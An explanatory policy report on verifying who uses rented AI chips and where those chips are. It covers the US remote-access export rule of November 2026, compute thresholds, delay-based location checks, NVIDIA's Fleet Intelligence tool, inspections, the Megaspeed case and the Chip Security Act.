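A cloud company that wants to know who is behind a tenant has to search the same incomplete company registers as a chip seller. Unlike a seller, it also has to trace the right to use a chip, which can pass through several companies in an afternoon while the chip stays in its rack.

### How computing power changes hands

In the simplest arrangement, the operator rents out a whole server. The tenant installs its own operating system and has all eight GPUs to itself, while the operator keeps control of the power, the network connection and the management controller. When the rental ends, the operator wipes the server and gives it to the next tenant.

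Tenants that don't need a whole server can share one. The operator can give each of eight tenants a virtual machine with one GPU. It can also split an H100 into as many as seven partitions with separate memory. A split GPU still has only one device credential, so an inspector who asks who was using a particular chip at a given time might get a list of seven companies.

Some tenants are resellers. A reseller might lease 500 GPUs for three years and rent them out by the hour to customers the operator doesn't know. Some of those customers may be resellers too.

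The company that benefits from the computing may not have an account on the machine. Suppose a firm in Shenzhen pays a developer in Singapore to train a model on rented GPUs. The firm sends its data and receives the finished model as a file, but every job runs under the developer's name. The developer could instead keep the model on the rented GPUs and answer the firm's requests over the internet, which is called serving the model.

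An earlier US programme, part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, allowed for some of these divisions. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes approvals for data centres in which different parties could own the building, guard it, own the computing equipment, control access to its systems and use the computing power. The US government never enforced the rule and has rescinded it.

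### What the operator's records show

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The customer's legal name, the capacity it ordered and whether it may resell | Whether the customer is a front for another company |
| Payment record | Which bank account paid | Where the money came from |
| Account record | Which user logged in, when and from which internet address | Whether the login came through a relay in another country |
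| Allocation log | Which GPUs each account had, and when | What the jobs were, and for whom |

The allocation log is normally the only record that connects a tenant with individual chips. An entry might show that account 4417 had eight GPUs from 3 March to 9 March. An inspector needs the GPUs' entity IDs to compare the entry with attestation results, but cloud software often identifies GPUs by its own numbers.

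The operator writes the log, so it could change an awkward entry later. To guard against this, it could give an auditor a hash of the log every night. The auditor could then detect any later change without reading the tenants' names in the meantime, but could not detect an entry that was false from the beginning.

### Binding a tenant to a machine

A tenant can attest a rented GPU to confirm that it is the GPU model they are paying for, runs current firmware and has confidential mode on. The result does not name the tenant, so a competitor with a copy could present it as their own.

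To make the result name the tenant, somebody has to add a separate identity. Suppose the tenant has a certificate from an authority that has checked its company registration. An inspector could then proceed as follows:

1. The inspector sends the tenant a fresh random number.
2. The tenant hashes the number together with its company certificate and sends the hash to the GPU as the nonce.
3. The GPU returns its signed report, which contains the hash.
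4. The tenant signs the report with its company key and sends everything to the inspector.
5. The inspector recomputes the hash and checks both signatures.

The GPU would need no changes, because its nonce is 32 bytes long, the same length as a SHA-256 hash. The exchange shows that someone with the tenant's key got a reply from that GPU, but not that the tenant ran any jobs there. The tenant might spend a minute attesting the GPU and then let another company use it for a month.

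The server's CPU can connect the tenant to the GPU more tightly. Evidence from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP (the current version of SEV) includes a 64-byte field that software inside the tenant's virtual machine can fill. The virtual machine creates a key pair and puts a hash of the public key in this field, and the tenant signs the same public key with its company key. If the virtual machine also attests the GPU, the inspector can follow the signatures from the company to the virtual machine to the GPU. The tenant could still lend the machine to another company, but that company's jobs would run in a virtual machine the tenant had certified as its own.

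Neither method reveals the Shenzhen firm in the earlier example, because the Singapore developer would truthfully sign as the tenant. A front company with a genuine certificate would also pass. The operator has to ask who the client behind the tenant is.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

In October 2023, the United States began requiring a licence to export advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The wording did not expressly cover rental. National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, as companies built data centres there to supply computing power to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new rule as a way to stop such arrangements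 from undermining the controls on physical shipments.

The central provision is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations. It requires a licence for an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country when all of the following are true:

- The item is an advanced AI chip, a server containing such chips, or certain related software or technology.
- The item is going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", either alone or across linked data centres.
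- The access is "to or for" a company that has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent does.
- The party sending or transferring the item has "knowledge" of this use.

Katten lists 24 embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Hong Kong counts as part of China. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" is broader in this law than in ordinary speech and includes awareness that something is highly probable.

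The rule also covers indirect access. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the preamble includes cases where an unrestricted tenant trains a model for a restricted company, takes part in the training, or merely provides models to it. The Shenzhen firm's contract with the Singapore developer would therefore be relevant whether the developer delivered the model or served it.

Operators cannot avoid the rule by buying servers assembled abroad. US export law often exempts a foreign-made product if only a small part of its value comes from controlled US components, but Morrison Foerster explain that this exemption does not apply when someone in the supply chain knows of a restricted use. Data centres that US companies run abroad are not exempt either. However, a Chinese company that rents GPUs inside the United States seems to fall outside section 744.24, because chips that stay in the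 country are not exported.

Licensing officers will consider each application case by case, which is more favourable than the presumption of denial that most direct sales to restricted companies face. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) introduced conditional case-by-case review in a separate rule in January 2026 for sales to China and Macau of chips rated below 21,000 TPP, such as NVIDIA's H200. A Chinese company might therefore have a better chance of a licence for renting the newer and faster B200 in Malaysia than for buying it.

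### Which companies count as restricted

Law firms have described the ownership test in different ways. Jones Day writes that the rule concerns entities located in, headquartered in, or owned or controlled by persons in the restricted countries. The rule's preamble, by the Bureau of Industry and Security, uses a narrower test for the licence, under which the company or its ultimate parent must be headquartered in one of those countries. The preamble mentions "direct or indirect ownership or control" when it describes how data centres and suppliers must check customers.

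A German manufacturer's sales office in Shanghai is not a restricted customer under this test, because neither the office nor its parent has its headquarters in China. If a fund in Beijing owns 30 percent of a cloud developer in Dubai, a supplier's checks should reveal the stake, but the stake alone doesn't make the developer restricted. A Singapore company wholly owned by a person living in Beijing has no parent company, so it would pass if its headquarters really were in Singapore.

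Investigating ownership is still useful because it often leads to the ultimate parent. But a company will reject some lawful business if it asks only whether a customer has Chinese shareholders, and it will miss foreign subsidiaries of Chinese groups if it checks only the customer's address.

### Questions to the data centre

A supplier has to find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including how it checks whether they have owners in the restricted countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the supplier should keep records of the answers. A supplier that ships without a licence must also tell the recipient that a later change to a restricted use would need authorisation.

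If the data centre refuses to answer or cannot, the supplier has a "red flag". Unless the supplier resolves it before shipping, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a restricted use. Suppliers therefore have a reason to ask, since ignorance is not a defence. The presumption also makes it harder for honest operators to buy chips in countries where privacy or bank secrecy law restricts what they can disclose. Such an operator could offer an externally audited summary of its customers by the country of their ultimate parent company, but the supplier would have to judge whether that was enough.

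Katten recommends that operators ask tenants to describe their intended uses, prohibit resale to restricted companies, and reserve the right to audit customers and suspend service. These terms give the operator a remedy if it discovers a breach, but they help it discover one only if it uses its right to audit.

The operator has to keep checking its tenants after the chips arrive, because a later change of use can require a licence. The Bureau can also notify individual companies that they need a licence for particular items or destinations.

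### The 90-day period and the recommender exclusion

Data centres that provided a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies before the rule was published have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027 and stresses that operators must have obtained the licence by then, not just applied for it.

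The consequences of missing the deadline are vague. An operator could face "future export restrictions", which suggests that it might be unable to buy more chips. WilmerHale point out that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition such a licence would exempt an operator from, or define "significant" for this purpose, although the Bureau seems to have the 12,000,000 figure in mind.

The rule excludes commercial recommender systems, which choose the products, posts or videos shown to users. To qualify, a system must be designed and used exclusively for ranking, filtering or suggesting, and it must not generate new content. The supplier must file a report that names the customer and gives the amount of computing power and the checks the supplier carried out.

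Suppose a Chinese shopping company rents 1,000 H100s in Thailand to rank products. The exclusion could apply. If the company also used the GPUs to write product descriptions, it would lose the exclusion, but the attestation results would be the same because they cover the GPUs' firmware, not the company's jobs. The operator would have to rely on the company's statement or examine its software.

Katten also found an apparent contradiction. Part of the preamble would let operators that serve recommender systems continue for 90 days before they needed a licence. The law firm advises companies to confirm that the exclusion is available before relying on it.

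### What 12 million TPP means in chips

Total processing performance (TPP) is the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. At that rating, 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight GPUs each, exceed the threshold of 12,000,000. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, gives a figure of about 750 chips. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 334 of them exceed the threshold.

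The rescinded AI Diffusion Rule would have let exporters send up to 26,900,000 TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year to each recipient in many countries without a licence. The new threshold is less than half as high, but it limits the computing power that restricted companies can access rather than the amount shipped to a recipient.

A tenant running 759 H100s at 40 percent of their peak speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, would reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 385 days. The US threshold therefore slows a restricted company down but does not prevent it from training a large model.

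TPP measures capacity, not use over time. A restricted tenant with 700 H100s for a year stays below the threshold, while one with 800 for a single day appears to exceed it. Shared GPUs are harder to count. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explain that aggregate TPP is the sum of the ratings of the chips in a group. If a tenant has one-seventh of each of 1,000 H100s, its proportional share is about 2.3 million TPP, but the chips' full ratings add up to 15.8 million. An operator with such tenants would be wise to ask the Bureau which figure to use.

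### Adding tenants together

If a Chinese group has subsidiaries in Singapore and the Netherlands, and each rents 400 H100s in the same data centre, each subsidiary has access to 6.32 million TPP and the two together have 12.64 million. The rule's counting method determines whether the two amounts must be added together.

| Restricted customers | Count each company | Count each corporate group | Count all restricted customers |
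|---|---|---|---|
| One Chinese company with 800 H100s | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Two subsidiaries of one Chinese parent, 400 each | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| Two unrelated Chinese companies, 400 each | No licence | No licence | Licence |

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer conclude that the rule does not make clear whether an operator must count separate restricted customers together. The preamble can be read more than one way because it refers in one place to access for "an entity" and in another to computing power for "companies". Katten advise operators to track the total for each customer group, which corresponds to the middle column. WilmerHale describe the Bureau as counting the access that restricted companies receive at a data centre, which is closer to the last column.

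If both subsidiaries are working for their parent, they probably cross the threshold whichever way the Bureau counts, because the data centre then provides 12.64 million TPP "for" a single company. If they run unrelated businesses, the answer is uncertain, and a cautious operator would add their TPP together.

The operator also has to add up access across linked data centres, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the Singapore subsidiary rents 500 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Germany, its access totals 14.2 million TPP when the sites are linked, but stays below the threshold at each site when they are not. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators consider separating the capacity they provide to restricted customers from the rest. This would make the count easier, but could also help an operator split one large customer's capacity into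 amounts below the threshold.

Splitting rentals across operators leaves a larger gap. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected cloud companies. It would have 3,500 in total, but no data centre or linked group would exceed 12,000,000 TPP, and no operator's records would show the total.

### The dispute over legal authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of goods, software and technology. The Bureau had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale sees the new rule as a significant exception to this advice and questions whether the Bureau has the authority to issue all of it.

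The Bureau's earlier support for the Remote Access Security Act strengthens the doubt. The bill would extend the 2018 Act to remote access through cloud services, and a critic can reasonably ask why the Bureau wanted a law to give it a power that it now claims to have. The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, according to Li, in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it had not become law when the Bureau issued the rule. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

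The Bureau's best answer is that the rule controls chips, not services. The export regulations have long treated a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer, and the Bureau already restricts some uses, such as work on weapons. On this view, renting 1,000 GPUs to a Chinese company is a new use of the GPUs, just as using them to design missiles would be. The argument is strongest when a supplier ships new chips to a data centre with a known Chinese customer. It is weaker for chips installed years ago, when the only new event is a rental contract between two foreign companies.

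A court may not settle the question soon. The 2018 Act exempts the department's export-control functions from the usual statutory procedure for challenging regulations, so an operator would need another basis for a lawsuit, such as a claim that the Bureau had exceeded its powers. Many operators also depend on future chip supplies and may prefer not to sue the agency that licenses those supplies.

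The Bureau also claims that some earlier rentals were already illegal. It interprets the words "for an entity" in the 2023 rule as covering a data centre abroad if a restricted company bought the chips or was the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50 percent of the computing power. It encourages companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's statements about past arrangements "contestable". In May 2026, the Bureau had told genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the regulations that its guidance did not require them to stop using chips they already had (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

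### Limits on share and limits on quantity

The older test depends on a customer's share of a data centre, while section 744.24 depends on quantity. A Chinese company with 300 of a data centre's 500 H100s has a 60 percent share and meets the older test, although it has only 4.7 million TPP. With 1,000 of a data centre's 10,000 H100s, it would have a 10 percent share, well below the older limit, but 15.8 million TPP.

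NVIDIA has reportedly limited Chinese customers' share of new cloud contracts. A manufacturer can impose this limit on its buyers by contract, without any dispute over the 2018 Act, and can refuse further sales to a cloud company that breaks it. But a share limit allows large operators more Chinese business than small ones. Under a hypothetical limit of 10 percent of capacity, a cloud company adding 20,000 H100s could rent 2,000 to Chinese customers and would need to consider a US licence. A company adding 2,000 could rent them only 200, far below the US threshold. The effect also depends on whether the share is measured by number of contracts, contract value or computing power, since one large contract can be worth more, or provide more computing power, than fifty small ones.

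### Customer checks and metering

Both kinds of limit require the operator to know who its customers are and how much each one uses. Customer checks identify them, mostly from documents and statements the customers supply. For metering, the operator's billing system already records GPU-hours for each account, and the operator could add up the TPP of the chips each account has at any moment.

Metering can reveal a customer that has split itself into several accounts. Suppose 20 apparently unrelated companies each rent 40 H100s, and each passes its identity check. Their combined 800 chips exceed the threshold. If they are training one model together, the GPUs must exchange large amounts of data throughout the run, and the operator would see heavy traffic between the accounts. Confidential computing would hide the contents of that traffic but usually not its volume or destination.

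This method works poorly for serving models. A model that fits on one server can answer requests without contacting any other server, so 100 copies in 20 accounts would produce no traffic linking them. Shared payment details or login addresses might still connect the accounts. Metering also fails against a front company that openly rents 800 GPUs but lies about who owns it, because the meter would count all 800 but attribute them to the wrong party.

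An operator that profits from a restricted tenant has a reason to falsify its usage readings as well as its customer file. Readings signed by the GPUs would be harder to falsify, but NVIDIA's attestation claims contain neither a usage counter nor a tenant field. Even if a chip had a signed counter, the operator or the tenant would still have to supply the tenant's name. An inspector could compare the signed totals with the operator's allocation log to find unreported use, such as 800 busy GPUs that the log lists as idle. A log with the right totals and a false tenant name would pass this comparison, so the inspector would also need the contract, the payment records and a check on the company behind them.

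Detailed metering could harm lawful tenants, since a record of when and how heavily a developer uses its GPUs could reveal its training schedule to a competitor. An operator could limit this risk by reporting only each customer group's highest total TPP in a month. That figure is enough to apply the threshold if the operator has grouped the companies correctly.

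## Linking an identified chip to a place and an inventory

Export controls also depend on where a chip is, so an inspector who has identified a GPU and its users still has to locate it. NVIDIA's attestation results have no location field. But a verifier can measure how long a chip takes to respond, and a fast response rules out distant locations.

### Distance from delay

In delay-based location, the verifier runs a computer at a known place, known as a landmark server. The landmark sends the chip a nonce, the chip signs it and returns it, and the landmark times the exchange. The chip cannot sign in advance because it does not know the nonce. The limit on its distance is

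distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time / 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels both ways. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows about 100 km of distance. Suppose the hypothetical server should be in Singapore. If a landmark there receives a GPU's signed answer after 5 milliseconds, the GPU is at most 500 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

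A cautious verifier could use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, because a radio link can be faster than fibre. The limit would then be 750 km, which still excludes Shenzhen.

Satellite positioning is more precise than measuring delay, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that the signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre and that an attacker can fake them. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, considers delay harder to fake and still precise enough for export controls.

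The formula gives a maximum distance but no minimum. A 40-millisecond response could come from Shenzhen or, if the connection is congested, from the next room.

### How network delay affects precision

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route, and the equipment along the way adds delays. If the detours and delays add 10 milliseconds to the 5 in the example, the limit grows from 500 km to 1,500 km. If they add 21 or more, the test no longer excludes Shenzhen. The time the GPU takes to sign also counts, so a signing time of 50 milliseconds would add 5,000 km to the limit. The verifier could subtract the signing time, but it would have to know the shortest time in which that GPU model can sign, because subtracting too much would make the GPU seem closer than it was.

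Repeating the test reduces the effect of congestion, because the verifier can use the shortest of a hundred round trips. It does not reduce the delay from the length of the cables or from the time the GPU takes to sign.

The precision an inspector needs depends on the distance to the nearest border. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from China, so a landmark there would need an answer within about 1.5 milliseconds to show that a GPU was not in China. The 5-millisecond answer in Singapore shows only that the GPU is within about 500 km, an area that also includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia.

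Each additional landmark narrows the area by adding a circle to the map, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes methods that turn each delay into an estimated distance and search for the position that best fits the estimates. These methods produce a single point, but they rely on assumptions about how the network normally behaves, which an operator may be able to manipulate. The overlap method relies only on the maximum signal speed and on honest landmarks.

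*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports a trial of the circle method on a rented cloud machine. The researchers measured the shortest round trips to the machine from known places, then tested its true site and 11 false ones, all data-centre locations around the world. The circles accepted the true site and excluded 9 of the 11 false ones. One of the 169 probes that responded had the wrong registered location, so its round trip of less than a millisecond was too short for its supposed distance. Its small circle would have excluded the true site, but the researchers discarded it by looking for the position that agreed with the most probes.

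The trial timed responses from the machine rather than signed responses from its GPU, so it is better evidence for calculating location from response times than for the whole method. Developers have prototyped a version with signed responses on NVIDIA's H100, but Avellar and Grunewald (2026) call the prototype rudimentary in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

### Ways around a delay test

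Simply relaying the nonce to a GPU in Shenzhen fails this test, because the round trip takes at least 26 milliseconds. But if someone copied the GPU's key to a computer in Singapore, that computer could sign the nonce immediately and pass.

An operator can also delay every response until the result no longer rules out any location. The regulator therefore needs a time limit for each chip and must treat persistently slow responses as a reason to investigate. To set the limit, it must know where the chip should be. Avellar and Grunewald suggest registering each chip at a specific location and placing more landmarks near countries with a high risk of diversion.

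They also warn that an operator could use dark fibre (spare cable it can rent for its own traffic) to make a chip seem closer. This works against a verifier that assumes ordinary internet speeds, but not against one that uses the maximum signal speed. Someone who takes over a landmark can report any delay they like, so a verifier should use more than one.

The largest gap is the period before installation, because a GPU in a crate cannot respond to a landmark. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that smuggling typically happens in transit. A rule could require every exported chip to respond to a landmark within, say, 60 days of shipment. The regulator would learn of a diversion two months late, but would have a list of the missing chips and their buyers.

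### How Fleet Intelligence works

NVIDIA's location tool is part of Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data-centre GPUs. The customer installs a small program, or agent, on each server. According to NVIDIA, the agent sends readings such as temperature, power use and errors to a cloud service the company runs. Every day, or on request, it also collects signed measurements from the GPU for an integrity check, and a dashboard shows the customer whether the GPU passed. Only Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs support this check, but Hopper GPUs still provide the other readings.

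The GPU's signature protects the measurements, but the other readings come from software on a machine that the operator controls. NVIDIA has published the agent's source code so customers can see what it collects. A dishonest operator could adapt that code to report false readings.

The dashboard groups servers into "compute zones", which can be physical sites or cloud locations. NVIDIA didn't explain in its announcement of the general release how the service checks that a server is in its zone. In December 2025, an NVIDIA official said the software would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with NVIDIA's servers, TRT World reported. NVIDIA has also confirmed to Reuters that the tool can show which country a chip is in, according to the news site Infobae.

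The service is free and open to owners, operators and cloud tenants. In the hypothetical case, the leasing company, the cloud company and the AI developer could each apply, although the leasing company would need the cloud company's help to install the agent. The name on the account is therefore not evidence of who owns the GPUs, or even of who runs the server. If the developer enrols the GPUs and then ends its rental, the GPUs may disappear from the service even though they haven't moved.

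Customers can see the location data for their own GPUs, but it is less clear who else can. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that NVIDIA does not automatically receive location data from every customer, even though the agent sends its readings to NVIDIA's cloud. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes NVIDIA as saying that customers can use the tool to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". This suggests that customers give the results to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). An auditor would do better to get the results directly from NVIDIA, because a customer could leave out unfavorable ones.

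### From optional tool to condition of business

Fleet Intelligence was optional when NVIDIA introduced it in December 2025 and when it became generally available in May 2026. NVIDIA then reportedly began to require it of companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official cloud partners. Partners get NVIDIA's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, which gives companies some incentive to accept the condition. According to Tom's Hardware, NVIDIA had not made clear whether existing partners would also have to enrol.

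On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in AI computing, to use the tool if they are outside the United States. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the requirement applies to "some" of these companies, while Business Standard reports no such limit. The requirement does not seem to cover general cloud companies or firms that buy GPUs for their own use.

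NVIDIA says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs but has not said out of how many, so outsiders cannot calculate the share. For comparison, one contract, between Google and SpaceX, is for about 110,000 GPUs. NVIDIA's figure also does not separate the GPUs that can take the integrity check from the Hopper GPUs that cannot.

Each operator's coverage matters as much as the total. If a cloud company buys 5,000 GPUs and enrols 4,000, its dashboard may show 4,000 passes and no failures. Finding the other 1,000 requires comparing the enrolled identifiers with a list of what the company bought. NVIDIA is well placed to make this comparison for its direct sales, but it may not know which GPUs a server maker or reseller passed on to which customer.

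### Inspections after delivery

NVIDIA also says it will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that its products are where they should be. Inspections can find hardware that no agent reports, and they work in data centres with no outside network connection.

In the procedure Avellar and Grunewald describe, the company submits its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a plan of the racks and its shipping records. Inspectors then check the serial numbers of a random sample, photograph the equipment and report any discrepancies. They need a reliable list to compare with what they find. The Bureau of Industry and Security has records of licences and shipments, but these accumulate and don't show what a site holds now.

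A US criminal case from 2026 shows how replicas could pass an inspection that only checks the serial numbers on labels. Prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro, a US server maker, with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. Tom's Hardware puts their value at around $2.5 billion. According to the indictment, the conspirators filled the inspected site with non-working replicas that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one of them posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm.

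A dummy server cannot sign a nonce. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first, then confirming the result by attesting a powered-on chip. The inspector should disconnect the server from outside networks before sending the nonce, because a replica with a hidden network link could forward the nonce to the real GPU elsewhere. An H100 needs a suitable CPU and confidential mode for this test, so the inspector should ask the operator to prepare some machines without revealing which ones will be tested.

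Video inspections cost less. Staff at the site carry a camera and follow an auditor's instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code that the auditor has just chosen. Unpredictable requests make it harder to substitute a recording or an AI-generated video, but they don't prevent staff from showing a convincing replica on live video.

Instead of sending an inspector, the Bureau could have the chip sent to it. Under this proposal, it would pick a serial number at random and give the operator 24 to 48 hours to send that GPU to a nearby US embassy or trade office. A GPU that had been moved from Malaysia to Shenzhen would probably not get back in time. Avellar and Grunewald think the burden would be small because data centres already replace faulty GPUs. They cite a study of 1,056 GPUs in which operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year. McNulty's failure rate of roughly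 9 percent is far higher, though not every failure requires a new GPU. Some cloud companies would dispute that the burden is small, since removing one GPU from a server of eight can interrupt a tenant's job.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, shows how hard it is for outsiders to check a manufacturer's count. Tom's Hardware reports that the research non-profit C4ADS has linked the company to $4.6 billion in hardware purchases. US and Singaporean authorities have been investigating it for more than a year over suspected diversion of chips to China. Infobae, citing NBC News, describes the US investigation as criminal. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with export law and will cooperate.

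In 2026 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company's dealings with Megaspeed and said, "we've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one." At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren called this a lie. She said that Megaspeed's chips were reportedly turning up in data centres and a data-centre project in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

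Huang told the committee that NVIDIA's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips. In his opening statement, quoted in Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026), he said he had seen the recent reports and wanted "to get to the bottom of this". Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports his testimony that NVIDIA's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025, five months before Huang said publicly that NVIDIA had found "no diversion" to China. The listing is hard to reconcile with a count that found no chips missing, but it doesn't prove that any were, because a company can stop selling to a customer as a precaution.

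Huang's count and Warren's claim could both be accurate. A count shows where chips were on one day, and a GPU counted in Malaysia in spring could be in Shanghai by autumn. Huang's remark gives no date or method for the count. Replicas could have deceived NVIDIA's staff if they read labels, but deceiving them would have been much harder if they had each GPU sign a fresh nonce on site. To support Warren's claim, someone would have to read the identifiers of the GPUs in Shanghai and match them with NVIDIA's records of what Megaspeed bought. Even a match would not show who had moved the GPUs, since Megaspeed might have sold them to another company first.

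The landlord's records would provide a rough check on the number of GPUs. In April 2026 the landlord of Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia ended the contract and gave the 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another cloud company. If each GPU needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, that capacity could run roughly 46,000 GPUs, so a count of 80,000 working GPUs in that building would have been too high. The end of a tenancy is also a good time for a new inspection, because any GPUs in the building have to be moved.

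Even an accurate count, like a delay test, would leave open who was using the chips.

According to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*, Huang also said at the hearing that he believed computers with NVIDIA chips were being smuggled into China, but that NVIDIA had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion. NVIDIA and its critics therefore now agree that smuggling occurs, but they still dispute its scale. In October 2026 the company called the diversion found so far "insignificant" compared with the computing capacity China already has.

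### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster sponsored a version in the House. The original text did not specify a technique for checking location. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export, using "feasible and appropriate" techniques, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*.

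A later draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), listed mechanisms that would count:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular certifications by a US-headquartered company that it can account for its chips and keeps them under continuous, secure control
- delay tests with a trusted landmark server
- other mechanisms accepted by the Secretary of Commerce

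The evidence from a delay test includes a signature from the chip, while a certification depends on the word of the company that has the chips. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) says the options in the committee's bill could include on-site audits, "legal attestations" and location trackers. A legal attestation is a statement signed by a company and is unrelated to attestation by a chip.

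The bill also requires companies with an export licence to tell the Commerce Department promptly if they obtain credible information that a chip has been diverted, according to a version from August 2025 published by the House Rules Committee. This duty could discourage companies from looking closely unless the location check is also compulsory.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026, and the Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill. In November the Trump administration had discussed the measure with lawmakers but had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

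The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. On the day of Huang's hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to include it in the final defence package. His was the last approval it needed from a lawmaker, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the package, as it had done every year for half a century. Eastland describes the requirement as a mechanism for "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If the final text offers that choice, an exporter could comply without measuring any delay.

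### Objections and replies

The US chip industry's main objection is that the technology is not ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Foster says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, but they never put it in writing, and NVIDIA has not confirmed his account. Better evidence came on 30 November, when NVIDIA told foreign cloud companies to use a tool that it says can verify identity and location. This weakens the objection for NVIDIA's newest chips, but it does not show that older chips or other manufacturers' chips could meet the same requirement.

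Supporters also point to Google, which already tracks the location of AI chips in its own data centres, as Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported. This example is of limited help, because an operator tracking its own chips has no reason to falsify their location.

The 180-day deadline was another concern, because major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute replies that NVIDIA's processors already contain the necessary key, so the manufacturer would need only new software. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that the work could take as little as six months. Petrie's argument holds for delay tests on chips that can already attest. A chip without a device credential would need a redesign, or its exporter would have to rely on inspections.

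Chinese objections concern control by a foreign government. China's cybersecurity regulator has asked NVIDIA whether location features could act as backdoors, which NVIDIA denies. *Will your next chip come with a tracker?* (2025), an article by the state broadcaster CGTN, presents the bill as a threat to global supply chains. In the United States, critics have compared location checks to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s government plan for encryption hardware with a built-in backdoor.

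The bill's supporters reply that it rules out such features. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause under which the law does not require anything that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". In a delay test, the chip only has to sign a nonce, so the test does not let the landmark access a tenant's data or turn the chip off. Whoever runs the landmarks would still learn roughly where each chip is, and a foreign government may object to that alone.

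The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that kill switches could come later, and cites proposals for chips that work only while their users renew a licence. Infobae reports that Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before going online, which gives this argument some support. It is therefore reasonable to fear a kill switch in the next bill, though that fear is hard to justify from the text of the present one.

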